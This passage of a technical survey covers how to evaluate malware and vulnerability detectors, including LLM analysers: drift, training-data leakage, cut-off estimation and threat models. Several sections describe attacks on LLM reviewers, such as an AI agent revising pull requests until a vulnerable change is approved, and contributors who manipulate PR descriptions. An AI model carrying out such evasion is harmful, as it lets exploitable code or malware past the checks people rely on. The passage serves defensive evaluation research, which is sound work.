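The study also tested whether the classifiers' uncertainty predicted their mistakes. The 400 least certain verdicts each month contained 17% to 31% of the errors, compared with about 12% for a random selection, so experts checking only those verdicts would have missed most errors. Rejecting uncertain apps lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps in nine of 16 combinations of classifier and uncertainty measure. In those cases, rejection removed correct detections faster than it removed errors. For the same verdicts from one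 detector, HCC, rejection raised the F1 score by 4.1 points under one uncertainty measure and lowered it by 13.3 under another.

The decline depended heavily on the dataset. When Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older Android collections, scores mostly held steady or improved. Chow and colleagues had already found a large gap between two of those collections, although both follow TESSERACT's three rules and the comparison covered the same years. HCC's average AUT was 0.91 on one and 0.72 on the other. The two collections differ in where their apps came from, which dates they use and how many antivirus engines had to flag an app for it to count as malware. Following the three rules is necessary for a fair test, but it does not make results from different datasets comparable.

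Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period with *LAMDA*, a collection of just over one million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained a standard decision-tree classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated it. Its F1 score was 97.5% on held-out apps from those two years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The score fell mainly because the classifier missed more malware. The share it missed rose from under 2% to 51% and then 64%, while the false positive rate stayed below 3%.

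The apps held back for the first score came from December of each year, so some were older than part of the training data, which may have made that score too high. The collection was also meant to have equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but malware was scarce in 2017 and from 2023 onwards, so those years have less of it. F1 depends on the share of malware, so this imbalance may explain part of its sharpest drops, which came in 2017 and 2024, but it does not explain the rise in missed malware.

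There is less evidence on LLM analysers, but it is more favourable. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that retrieves known code similar to the file being examined and gives it to a language model, which uses it to reach a verdict. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.968 on files from June to September 2023 to 0.951 on files from June to December 2024. A conventional classifier from the EMBER project fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over the same periods. *AsmRAG* attributes its result to new variants sharing malicious logic with old ones even when their surface features change. That is plausible, but the date split applies to the database of known code, not to the language model's training data, which may include some of the later malware or reports about it.

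Lu and Lagaisse argue that even testing a vulnerability detector on entirely separate projects does not show whether it can find flaws disclosed after its training data, so testers still need to include later flaws.

### What later samples cannot show

Malware authors respond to the defences they face. They wrote the malware of 2024 to get past the products in use that year, and perhaps the app stores' own checks. They could not have adapted it to an analyser that did not yet exist or that they had never heard of. A new LLM analyser may therefore do well on that malware because nobody had tried to fool it.

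A Windows-focused dataset shows how closely samples reflect the security tools of their time. *EMBER2024* (2025) covers 3.2 million files and includes a separate "challenge" set of malware that initially evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that this set contains 6,315 files. The classifier released with the dataset detects 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test set at a 1% false positive rate, and substantially less in the challenge set. The challenge set is a harder and more useful test than the ordinary one, but its files were selected because they evaded antivirus products, and someone trying to evade this classifier might make quite different changes.

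The way researchers label malware narrows the sample further. Many datasets count an app as malicious only if several antivirus engines flag it, and they discard apps that fewer engines flag. In AndroZoo, a threshold of four engines excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags. Chow and colleagues rebuilt one dataset with different thresholds and tested HCC on the last 18 months of data. AUT was 0.84 with the original threshold of 15 engines, 0.79 with four and 0.68 with two. On a second dataset, the threshold made no clear difference. At any threshold, malware that no engine flags is either missing from the test set or labeled harmless, so the evaluation doesn't penalize a tool for failing to detect it.

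A falling curve is just as hard to interpret. Performance can decline because attackers adapt or legitimate software changes, and Herzog and colleagues name a third cause, classifiers that rely on features that do not last. A monthly score cannot distinguish these causes or show that anyone has targeted the tool.

Pendlebury and colleagues describe attacks on machine learning as "artificially induced worst-case concept drift". The description fits because attacks, like natural drift, confront the classifier with samples unlike its training data. But samples from later dates reflect the changes that happened to occur, whereas a targeted attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. Good average performance on later samples therefore does not guarantee any minimum performance against a targeted attacker.

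Experiments support measuring performance on ordinary later samples separately from performance under attack. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured both for malware detectors over three years and found them largely independent. No earlier defence in the comparison improved both. Adding active learning to classifiers trained to resist attack made them better on new samples but easier to evade, although the paper's own combined method largely avoided this trade-off. Researchers studied the two problems separately until recently, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), which presents the first study of attacks on detectors that adapt to drift.

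## Test samples the model may have seen in training

Sorting samples by date controls what a tester puts into a classifier's training set, but not what a language model was already trained on. Suppose a tester builds a detector from 2019 malware and tests it on 2020 malware, using a language model whose training data runs to 2025. Even though the split is in date order, the model may have learned from the test samples or from what people wrote about them.

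Vulnerability tests also often include samples the model may have seen in training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used fixes for flaws from 2016 to 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on part of this data and tested it on 2,026 other functions. It classified 72.0% correctly, compared with 60.4% for CodeT5+, the best of the smaller models. GPT-4o's general training data runs to October 2023, so it covers almost the whole period. The researchers split the functions at random, but splitting by date would not have removed this overlap.

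### What a model may know about a sample

In 2025, Linux developers disclosed a flaw listed as CVE-2025-37791 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A function used the size of a pointer, which holds the address of some data, where it needed the size of the data itself, and the fix added one character.

A model could have memorised the sample, so that it can reproduce the function's text. It could have learned the published answer, for instance from the catalogue entry or the fix, without being able to reproduce the code. Or it could have learned only that programmers often confuse the size of a pointer with the size of the data. For malware, the equivalent of this third case is having learned how a family behaves without having seen the particular file.

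Training on the published answer to a test sample inflates a model's score most directly, because the model will have no such answer for a flaw that hasn't been discovered yet. Memorising the sample without its answer helps less. For example, Linux is public, so a model may well have trained on a faulty function as ordinary code long before anyone noticed the flaw.

General knowledge is harder to classify. An analyser that recognises a malware family from published reports is working as intended. But if a test is meant to show how a tool from September 2019 would have handled malware from 2020, a report written in 2021 contains information that nobody had at the time.

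Answers can also reach the model through its input. Saul and colleagues deleted fields such as verdicts and detection labels from their sandbox logs before giving the logs to a model. Shu and colleagues removed comments from code, partly because a comment may describe the vulnerability.

### How Trident works

Trident, the malware detector built by Saul and colleagues, combines three sources of evidence in a majority vote. They evaluated it on BODMAS, a public collection of dated Windows programs, using the 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless files for which they could obtain sandbox logs. They trained it on files from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it on the twelve months from October 2019 to September 2020, although they also used October to tune the system.

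The first source of evidence is a set of rules that a program can check against a file's log. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 rules by picking out suspicious behaviour in the logs of 4,307 malicious files from the training month. The researchers kept a rule only if it worked technically, matched the file it came from and matched none of the 7,006 harmless files from the same month. For example, they rejected a rule that looked for changes to internet proxy settings because 158 of the harmless files also made such changes.

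Many of the 8,648 surviving rules were near-duplicates, so the researchers grouped them by name into 2,396 clusters. A file counts as benign if it matches no rules, malicious if it matches more than six clusters, and uncertain otherwise.

The second source is a conventional static malware classifier, which examines a file without running it. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third is Gemini's verdict on the log, which Trident requests only when the rules and the static classifier disagree. If the vote is tied, as it was for 1.2% of files, the static classifier's confidence determines the result.

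The table gives averages over the test months.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone, any match counts | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 |
| Rules, with Gemini judging uncertain files | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The difference was larger at the end of the year than on average. Trident and the static classifier both started with an F1 score of about 0.975. Trident finished at the same level, while the static classifier fell to 0.91. The next table shows the share of malware that the static classifier and the rules with Gemini each missed in the first and last test months. "Known" families are those with members in the training month.

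| Malware missed | Static classifier | Rules with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Known families, October 2019 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Known families, September 2020 | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| New families, October 2019 | 50.3% | 24.1% |
| New families, September 2020 | 27.0% | 16.8% |

The rules mostly failed on files with sparse logs, because the malware had either detected the sandbox or crashed. The static classifier does not need a log, so the combination did better than either part.

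### Why the rules may have lasted

Saul and colleagues argue that malicious behaviour changes more slowly than file features. In one example, the static classifier missed a file from a family that first appeared in the data in January 2020, but the rules caught it because it behaved like three older families.

That cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained conventional classifiers on the same sandbox logs, and these performed worse in the last six months while the rules held steady. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the language model's broad knowledge. In an earlier dataset, for instance, the word "Spotify" occurred only in malware, so a conventional classifier could treat it as a warning sign, whereas a language model would recognise it as the name of a music service.

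Gemini's broad knowledge could include hindsight, because its training data runs to January 2025, more than four years past the last test month. The static classifier learned only from files available in September 2019. The comparison with monthly retraining is also uneven, because although Trident needed no new expert labels during the test year, Gemini may already have learned from what experts published about that year's malware.

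Gemini's direct verdicts are more exposed to this problem than the rules are. When Gemini gives a verdict, it reads the test file's log, so it could recognise the file or its family. Each rule describes behaviour in a 2019 log, and the rules were final before the test began. Training on later malware could therefore help the rules only indirectly, by steering Gemini towards behaviour that would remain common.

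### The check on 2026 malware

To test for leakage, Saul and colleagues collected logs for 4,896 malicious files first seen in 2026, at least a year after Gemini's cut-off. They drew the files as evenly as they could from 520 families. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the same cut-off, wrote new rules from 4,307 of the files, and they tested those rules on the other 589. Recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% for the rules alone on the old data. They concluded that leakage does not explain the rules' success.

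The result is good evidence that Gemini can write effective rules for malware it has never seen, and it makes a large leakage effect unlikely. A small effect is still possible, because with 589 files the margin of error on recall is about ±2 percentage points. That is close to Trident's average recall advantage over the static classifier, which was only 2.8 points.

The two recall figures also come from different kinds of test. The old figure is an average over twelve months after the malware from which Gemini wrote the rules. In the new test, the rules and the test files come from the same 2026 collection, with no reported separation by date. Families averaged about nine files each, so many test files probably had relatives among the files used to write the rules. That overlap makes the new test easier, which could hide a drop in recall due to the absence of leakage. However, the even spread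 of files across families may have made the new test harder.

The check covered only the rules and counted any match as a detection. It did not test Gemini's direct verdicts, where leakage is more plausible, or the complete Trident system.

It also provides no false positive rate for 2026. The researchers had no new harmless files, partly because copyright often prevents people from sharing commercial software, so they filtered the new rules against the harmless files from 2019. Even on the old data, rules that had matched none of the 7,006 harmless files flagged 1.6% of harmless files in later months. The filter may work less well for 2026 rules. A rule that picks up something common to all recent programs, or to recent sandbox logs, would match no harmless file from 2019 and would detect 2026 malware very well, but it would also flag much of the harmless software of 2026.

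The check also doesn't measure how long the new rules will keep working. To measure that, a tester would have to run the rules unchanged on malicious and harmless files from later months.

### Leaking test data on purpose

Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked test samples into training data to measure how much this can raise a model's score. They used three vulnerability datasets, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, and trained CodeT5+ on 60% of each. They then trained other versions with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test functions and their labels added. They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

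Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as the leaked share grew. For comparison, Saul and colleagues found a difference of 0.016 between Trident and the static classifier. A modest leak can therefore change a score by more than the differences researchers use to rank detectors.

The figure does not transfer directly to commercial models. CodeT5+ was trained for exactly this task, with up to ten passes over the leaked functions and their correct labels. A general model's training data might include a function only once, unlabeled, among vast amounts of other text.

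### Searching for memorised text

Evertz and colleagues then looked for signs that existing models had trained on PrimeVul, which comes from well-known public projects. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 100 *commits*, or recorded code changes, they gave each model the project name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the developer's message, and asked for the full message. They did the same with 100 functions, supplying the first half of the code.

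No model reproduced any message or function, even when the researchers accepted answers that shared 75% of their words with the original. Because safety training can suppress memorised text, they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete commit messages, a method that had exposed memorised text in earlier research. It still reproduced none of the originals. The researchers also found no pages from the relevant projects in the web archives listed in the paper on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

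They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case. It is strong evidence against widespread word-for-word memorisation. It is weaker evidence that the models never trained on the data, for several reasons:

- A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Someone who has read that a function was vulnerable may remember the fact and none of the code.
- A different prompt might succeed where these failed.
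- Finding none in 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.
- The GPT-3 paper dates from 2020, so its list of archives reveals little about the data used for later models, which may also include code taken directly from GitHub.

A failed probe does not rule out that the model saw the sample in training, although a successful one would prove that it did. The probes also did not require the model to say whether a function was vulnerable, so they could not detect knowledge of the published answer. To find out whether leakage affected a score, a tester needs samples whose answers appeared after the model's training ended.

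### Comparing scores before and after the cut-off

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark of 30,637 Java functions linked to 1,740 catalogued vulnerabilities. Each function carries the publication date of its linked vulnerability. For each model, the benchmark separates functions dated up to the training cut-off, which the model may have seen, from later ones. The counts below are for the full date-ordered test set of 12,139 functions, but because of cost the F1 scores come from a sample of only 200.

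| Model | Assumed cut-off | Possibly seen | Published later | F1, all samples | F1, later samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 1,516 | 10,623 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 3,880 | 8,259 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 5,299 | 6,840 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 7,194 | 4,945 | 0.444 | 0.480 |

If memorised answers were raising the scores, F1 should fall when the older samples are left out. It fell slightly for DeepSeek-V3 and rose for the other three models. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models improved, which does not match their figures for DeepSeek-V3. They suggest that the older vulnerabilities were harder.

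The sample of 200 is too small to settle the question. If it has the same mix of dates as the full test set, leaving out the older samples would remove only about 25 for GPT-4o. For Claude Sonnet 4, it would leave about 80, of which perhaps 14 are vulnerable, so a few different verdicts could reverse the result.

Even in a larger sample, vulnerabilities from different years may differ in difficulty. A model with an earlier training cut-off can serve as a control. GPT-4o, for example, should not have seen flaws published in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have. If Claude Sonnet 4's performance dropped much more than GPT-4o's from the 2024 flaws to those from late 2025, leakage would be a more convincing explanation than difficulty.

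Evertz and colleagues also recommend comparing scores on samples from before and after the cut-off. They write that a significant drop on the later samples may indicate the absence of leakage, but this appears to be a slip, because leakage would produce such a drop.

The benchmark also includes small models whose general training ended before the test period began. Their scores still depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. UniXcoder, a small model for code, scored 0.446 with a random split, 0.298 when no project appeared in both training and test data, and 0.171 with a split by date. The ordinary precautions in splitting data are therefore still necessary when a model's general training ended before the test period.

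### Recent malicious packages

In *MALTOTAL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for malicious packages. Their detector extracts the parts of a package related to sensitive operations, such as running commands or sending data, and asks a language model whether they are malicious. Their main benchmark contains 6,626 malicious Python and JavaScript packages, all released before May 2024. To check for leakage, they added 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, half in each language, and ran the detector with two models.

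| Model and language | Recall, older packages | Recall, recent packages | F1, older | F1, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 96.9% | 92.6% | 0.963 | 0.941 |
| DeepSeek-V3, JavaScript | 88.9% | 92.5% | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| GPT-4o, Python | 97.0% | 91.0% | 0.978 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4o, JavaScript | 91.9% | 90.4% | 0.931 | 0.892 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that leakage may give a slight advantage but does not undermine their results. The recent scores show that the detector works on packages the models are very unlikely to have seen, but it is less clear how much of the decline comes from leakage. With 130 packages per language, the margin of error on the recent recall figures is about five percentage points, and only the six-point fall for GPT-4o on Python exceeds it. Changes in the malware between 2024 and 2025 could also have caused that fall.

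The older set may also include packages that were new to GPT-4o, because it extends to May 2024 and the model's training data ends in October 2023. The precision and F1 scores on the recent packages call for more caution than the recall scores, because the paper does not describe the harmless packages used to calculate them.

### Finding out when training ended

All these comparisons depend on knowing the cut-off. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate it from how well models answer questions about the news. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers selected 1,713 about events from 2021 to 2025 whose answers they judged nobody could have reliably predicted. The model that drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average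 grade changed abruptly.

For GPT-4o, the estimate matched OpenAI's stated cut-off of October 2023. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the estimate was September 2023, but OpenAI states June 2024 or later, depending on the source, and Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024. When asked, the model gave September 2021, so asking a model for its cut-off is unreliable.

Some models' knowledge of events declined in more than one step. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps may reflect separate stages of training. However, a model trained to decline questions about recent events can appear to know less than it does, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about the last period.

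Choosing a cut-off date that is too early risks leakage. A tester who used September 2023 for gpt-oss-120b would treat ten months of possible training data as unseen. A model's knowledge of news is also only a rough guide to its knowledge of code, because a company may collect code on a different schedule. The cautious choice is the latest plausible date. Szolnoki and Antal used March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, two months later than the cut-off listed in *LLMLagBench*. Even a correct cut-off does not prevent leakage if the analyser can look up the answer on the web during the test.

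### Newly disclosed vulnerabilities

For a model that anyone can download, the release date is a firmer limit on the training data than an estimated cut-off, because a fixed copy cannot have been trained on anything published later. Lu and Lagaisse relied on this for VentiVul, the source of the 263 vulnerable and patched pairs on which four LLMs did worse than chance. It covers 200 vulnerabilities disclosed from 1 May 2025 onwards, 100 each from Linux and Chromium, and all four models were released before that date. Lu and Lagaisse fixed the number in advance and went through the public records in order of disclosure, so they could not favour vulnerabilities that the models did badly on.

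They also guarded against leakage through the prompt. When they gave a model worked examples from the dataset, they removed both versions of each example function from the test.

The full test set contains 13,326 functions, most of them unrelated code from the same files. About 2% of the functions are vulnerable, so a tool that flagged every function would have an F1 score of about 0.039. When unusable answers counted as errors, the best LLM, Mistral Small, scored 0.054, although it flagged at least one vulnerable function for 46% of the vulnerabilities. Leaving those answers out raised the highest score among the LLMs to 0.082.

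These low scores do not show that leakage inflated earlier results, because Lu and Lagaisse did not run the same LLMs on older vulnerabilities for comparison. Large drops can also have other causes. LineVul, trained on BigVul, scored 0.91 on BigVul's test set and 0.07 on VentiVul, even though the researchers had removed duplicates between its training and test functions. VentiVul has a smaller share of vulnerable code, and its builders checked the vulnerable functions and their fixes by hand.

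A late disclosure date does not guarantee that a model has seen nothing relevant, because developers sometimes publish a fix before the vulnerability appears in the catalogue. Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that dates alone cannot fully exclude contamination. The late dates also help only with models released before May 2025, since a newer model may have trained on the vulnerabilities, their fixes and VentiVul itself.

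## Defining what the attacker knows and can change

Testing a model on samples it has never seen shows how it handles new material, but those samples may not have been designed to fool it. To test a tool under attack, the tester first has to specify the attacker in a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can try.

### Writing a threat model

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung et al., 2026) sets out a threat model in which an attacker tries to get malware past an LLM analyser that examines files without running them.

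| Part | Choi and colleagues' attacker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Turn a "malicious" verdict into "benign"; a downgrade to "suspicious" or "unknown" is a partial success |
| Knowledge | Nothing about the prompt, the model's parameters and settings, or any later processing |
| Access | Can submit a file and see the verdict, confidence score and explanation |
| Permitted changes | Can add content that never runs and edit some metadata, but must not alter what the program does |
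| Query budget | One submission per sample |

The *query budget* is the number of times the attacker may submit a sample and see the result. Choi and colleagues allowed one submission because a triage service normally analyses each file once. The attacker can see the explanation but has no chance to use it, so the experiment tests a *fixed attack*, a manipulation prepared in advance and not changed in response to the tool. However, someone who uploads 20 slightly different versions of a file gets 20 verdicts, so a realistic budget has to count all versions of a sample together.

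Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, measured how much the attacker's access matters. Each test began with a pull request that reintroduced one of 159 known vulnerabilities. The attacker, an AI agent, had a working exploit and up to five rounds of review in which to revise the code. The attack succeeded if the reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, approved a version that was still exploitable.

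The attacker succeeded on 11.9% of the vulnerabilities when it saw only the verdict, 15.7% when it also saw which code the reviewer objected to, and 20.8% when it saw the full explanation. Only the difference between 11.9% and 20.8% was statistically significant. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the rate rose to 44.0%, although neither permission alone made a clear difference.

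A threat model should also include the cost of the attack. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the model calls cost $421 for the attacks limited to code and $552 for those with the widest permissions, or less than $4 per vulnerability. These figures exclude the work of finding a suitable flaw, because the attacker started with one.

### Three kinds of attacker

The right threat model depends on who submits the material.

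| | Outside malware author | Package maintainer | Code contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted verdict | "Benign" for a malicious file | "Benign" for a malicious release | "Safe", or approval, for a vulnerable change |
| Can change | The file, including its text and metadata | The package's code, name and description | The proposed code, its description and replies to the reviewer |
| Must preserve | What the malware does | The malicious behaviour, and often the package's normal functions | An exploitable flaw in working software |
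| Typical feedback | Verdicts from public scanners | Whether the registry removes the release | Review comments over several rounds |

*CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on preparing package code for LLM-based detectors, covers attackers who publish a malicious package and attackers who take over an existing one, for instance by compromising a developer's account. An attacker who takes over a package inherits its reputation and users, but has to keep it working to avoid notice. The paper also assumes that harmless packages contain many of the patterns that attackers use to hide code, so a test needs harmless packages with those patterns to expose tools that flag every package containing them.

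Contributors differ in what they can change. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), the attacker can commit code to the project but tries to change the verdict only through the accompanying information, such as the title, branch name and commit messages. The paper assumes that the project has no strong identity checks or that the attacker can get around them, so a project with effective checks would face a weaker attacker.

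In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) model a contributor who spreads an attack over time. They divided each of 208 test attacks into two to eight pull requests, and the vulnerability exists only once the project has merged them all. A threat model that allows only one pull request excludes this attacker.

### Changing the features is not changing the program

Let x be the list of features that a conventional malware classifier computes from a program. In a *feature-space attack*, the researcher looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ as benign. An attacker can usually make such a change to an image by setting the pixels to their new values, but for software there is generally no way to work backwards from x + δ to a program that has those features and still does its job.

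A *problem-space attack* changes the program itself. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why the program's features often change in ways the attacker didn't intend. Adding one function call may also require adding its inputs and the code it depends on, which alters other features. They call these *side-effect features*, η. If the original program has features x and the attacker intends to change them by δ, the modified program has features x + δ + η. The side effects can make the program look more or less malicious.

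Unplanned changes can also outnumber planned ones. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) repaired the code for Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on the Android detector DREBIN, then reran the attack. The attack's own estimate was 5.0 changed features per app on average, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful feature-space attack is necessary but not sufficient for a problem-space attack. If no permissible change to a program's features could fool a classifier, no permissible change to the program itself could either. If such a feature change exists, an attacker may still be unable to build a program with the changed features. If a search finds no such feature change, the search may have been too weak to find one that exists.

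An LLM analyser has no fixed list of features, but a tester can make a similar mistake by editing the text extracted from a file instead of the file itself. *MARS* includes such tests. In one, the researchers deleted the indicators used by a set of fixed rules. A malware author might be unable to remove those indicators without breaking the program, so the paper notes that its results do not establish robustness to changed programs or adaptive manipulation.

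### Four constraints and how to check them

Pierazzi and colleagues recommend defining four constraints for any problem-space attack: the available transformations, the behaviour to preserve, plausibility, and robustness to preprocessing.

The *available transformations* are the edits the attacker may make. For example, an attacker may be allowed to add code but not remove any. An evaluator can compare the original and modified samples to confirm that the attacker made only permitted edits.

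*Preserved semantics* means that the program still does what the attacker needs. A *functionality-preserving change* alters how code looks to the analyser but not what it does when run. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence relative to a set of tests. The original and modified programs must give the same result on every test, but they may still differ in ways the tests don't cover.

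In their own attack, Pierazzi and colleagues added only code that should never run, then checked that the modified apps installed and started. Scano and colleagues applied a stricter test to several Android attacks. They ran each original app and its modified version on a phone for four minutes, with the same simulated user actions, and compared error logs and calls to selected Android functions.

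| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Same monitored behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Elsewhere, Scano and colleagues give 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack. Either way, the installation test missed a good deal of changed behaviour. Counting apps that no longer work can also inflate success rates. AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN with 84% of apps in one test, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% both evaded it and still worked. They multiplied the evasion rate by the share of working apps, which assumes that apps that evade detection break as often as the rest.

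A comparison of behaviour can also be wrong. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures came from a limitation of the monitoring software. A four-minute run could also miss damage to something the malware does later. Programs can also behave differently from run to run. *Tarallo* (2025) reports that behaviour was preserved in 89% of cases when original and modified Windows malware were each run five times in a sandbox. Some of the remaining differences may be random variation, which an evaluator can estimate by comparing repeated runs of the original.

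For vulnerable code, the evaluator needs a working exploit. Gong and colleagues required one that succeeded on the approved code, failed on the developers' real fix, and violated the same security property as the original flaw. Without this check, they would have counted a repair as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues also required the project's ordinary tests to pass and the exploit to fail when they left out any one part of the attack.

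*Plausibility* means that the sample looks genuine to a person who inspects it, so assessing it usually requires human judges. In Wang and colleagues' study, two reviewers independently assessed every attack, including whether its pull requests were plausible, and agreed in 94.1% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87. But the reviewers were checking samples for a benchmark of attacks, so their agreement does not show that an unsuspecting developer would accept the same pull requests.

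How plausible an attacker's changes must look depends on whether a person will inspect them. Image researchers often limit how many pixels an attacker may change, because the picture has to look the same to a person. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that this reasoning does not apply to malware. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does harm, and people may never read those bytes. Plausibility matters more in a pull request, since people may well read both the code and the description.

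*Robustness to preprocessing* means the change survives the steps before the model, such as a filter that removes unused code. To check this, an evaluator has to submit the sample to the complete tool and record what reaches the model. For instance, Sava and colleagues' Windows pipeline reads only selected functions, so a change elsewhere in the code might never reach its model. An experiment that pastes the altered code into a prompt would overstate how well that attack works.

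### One detector under two threat models

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026) tested defences against two very different attackers. The detector, AdvDA, converts Windows programs into images and adapts to concept drift through monthly updates. Each update combined older training data with 500 labelled samples from the latest month, and the researchers then tested the detector on the following month. They used five test months, August to December 2024, and set alarm thresholds for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

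One attacker knows everything about the model and can change every pixel of the image slightly, but does not have to produce a program that matches the altered image. The other knows only what kind of input the model uses and can see the model's score for each submitted file. This second attacker has to edit the program itself, using changes designed to preserve its behaviour, and can enlarge the file by at most 5%.

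The researchers compared nine versions of the detector. One had no defence, six had trained on images altered by the full-knowledge attack, and two had trained on programs altered by the file-editing attack. To compare them fairly, they attacked only malware that all nine versions detected, which left between 54 and 541 samples for each month and threshold. This excludes the malware that was hardest to detect before any attack.

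The table gives averages for the undefended detector and two of the defended ones. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked samples for which the attacker gets the verdict they want. Here the denominator is the shared set of detected malware. Recall is measured on unaltered malware.

| Detector | Small pixel changes | Larger pixel changes | File edits | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
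| Trained on small pixel changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained on file edits | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Neither defence protected against the other attack. Training on small pixel changes also gave little protection against larger ones. A version trained on the larger changes cut their success rate to 12.1%, but its recall on unaltered malware was only 57.5%.

File edits succeeded least often, 3.2% of the time, against a version trained on many more edited programs. That version would rank first by attack success rate alone, but its recall was only 31.3%, so an attacker would often have got past it without editing anything.

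The success rate also depends on the detector. The researchers' file-editing attack worked on only 12.9% of samples against the undefended AdvDA but on over 90% against another detector, MalConv. The researchers suggest that AdvDA's image network is insensitive to small, local changes.

The two attackers differ in both knowledge and permitted changes, so the experiment cannot show which difference kept the defences from transferring. A useful third case would be an attacker with full knowledge who must still produce a working program. The 100% success rate for pixel changes does not indicate how often this attacker would succeed.

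The researchers conclude that robustness is a property "of the model-threat pairing", not of the model alone. Calling a tool "robust" without describing the attacker is therefore too vague to test. A usable claim about the detector trained on file edits would be that an attacker with access to its scores used a specified set of edits to get 5.1% of previously detected malware past the detector, averaged over three stated false positive rates. The claim would also need to include the query budget and the recall on unaltered malware. It would not cover an attacker who can make other changes.

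### Realistic and worst-case attackers

Many security practitioners consider the strongest threat models unrealistic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers in practice use simple tactics against machine learning systems. Gradients show how to change an input to shift a model's output, and computing them normally requires access to the model's parameters. The paper calls for precise threat models that account for the attacker's costs.

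*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders usually cannot inspect or query. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) adds that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

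The usual reply is that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Pierazzi and colleagues assume full knowledge for this reason, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if everything except its key is public. Attackers also improve, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that defences must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It describes defences that looked strong because standard gradient-based attacks failed against them, and reports new attacks that got around seven of the nine defences examined.

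That result also shows that a test can miss the worst case even when the attacker has full knowledge, because the test covers only the attacks that someone has tried. The earlier attacks had failed because they were poorly suited to the defences, so their failure was weak evidence of what a better attack could do.

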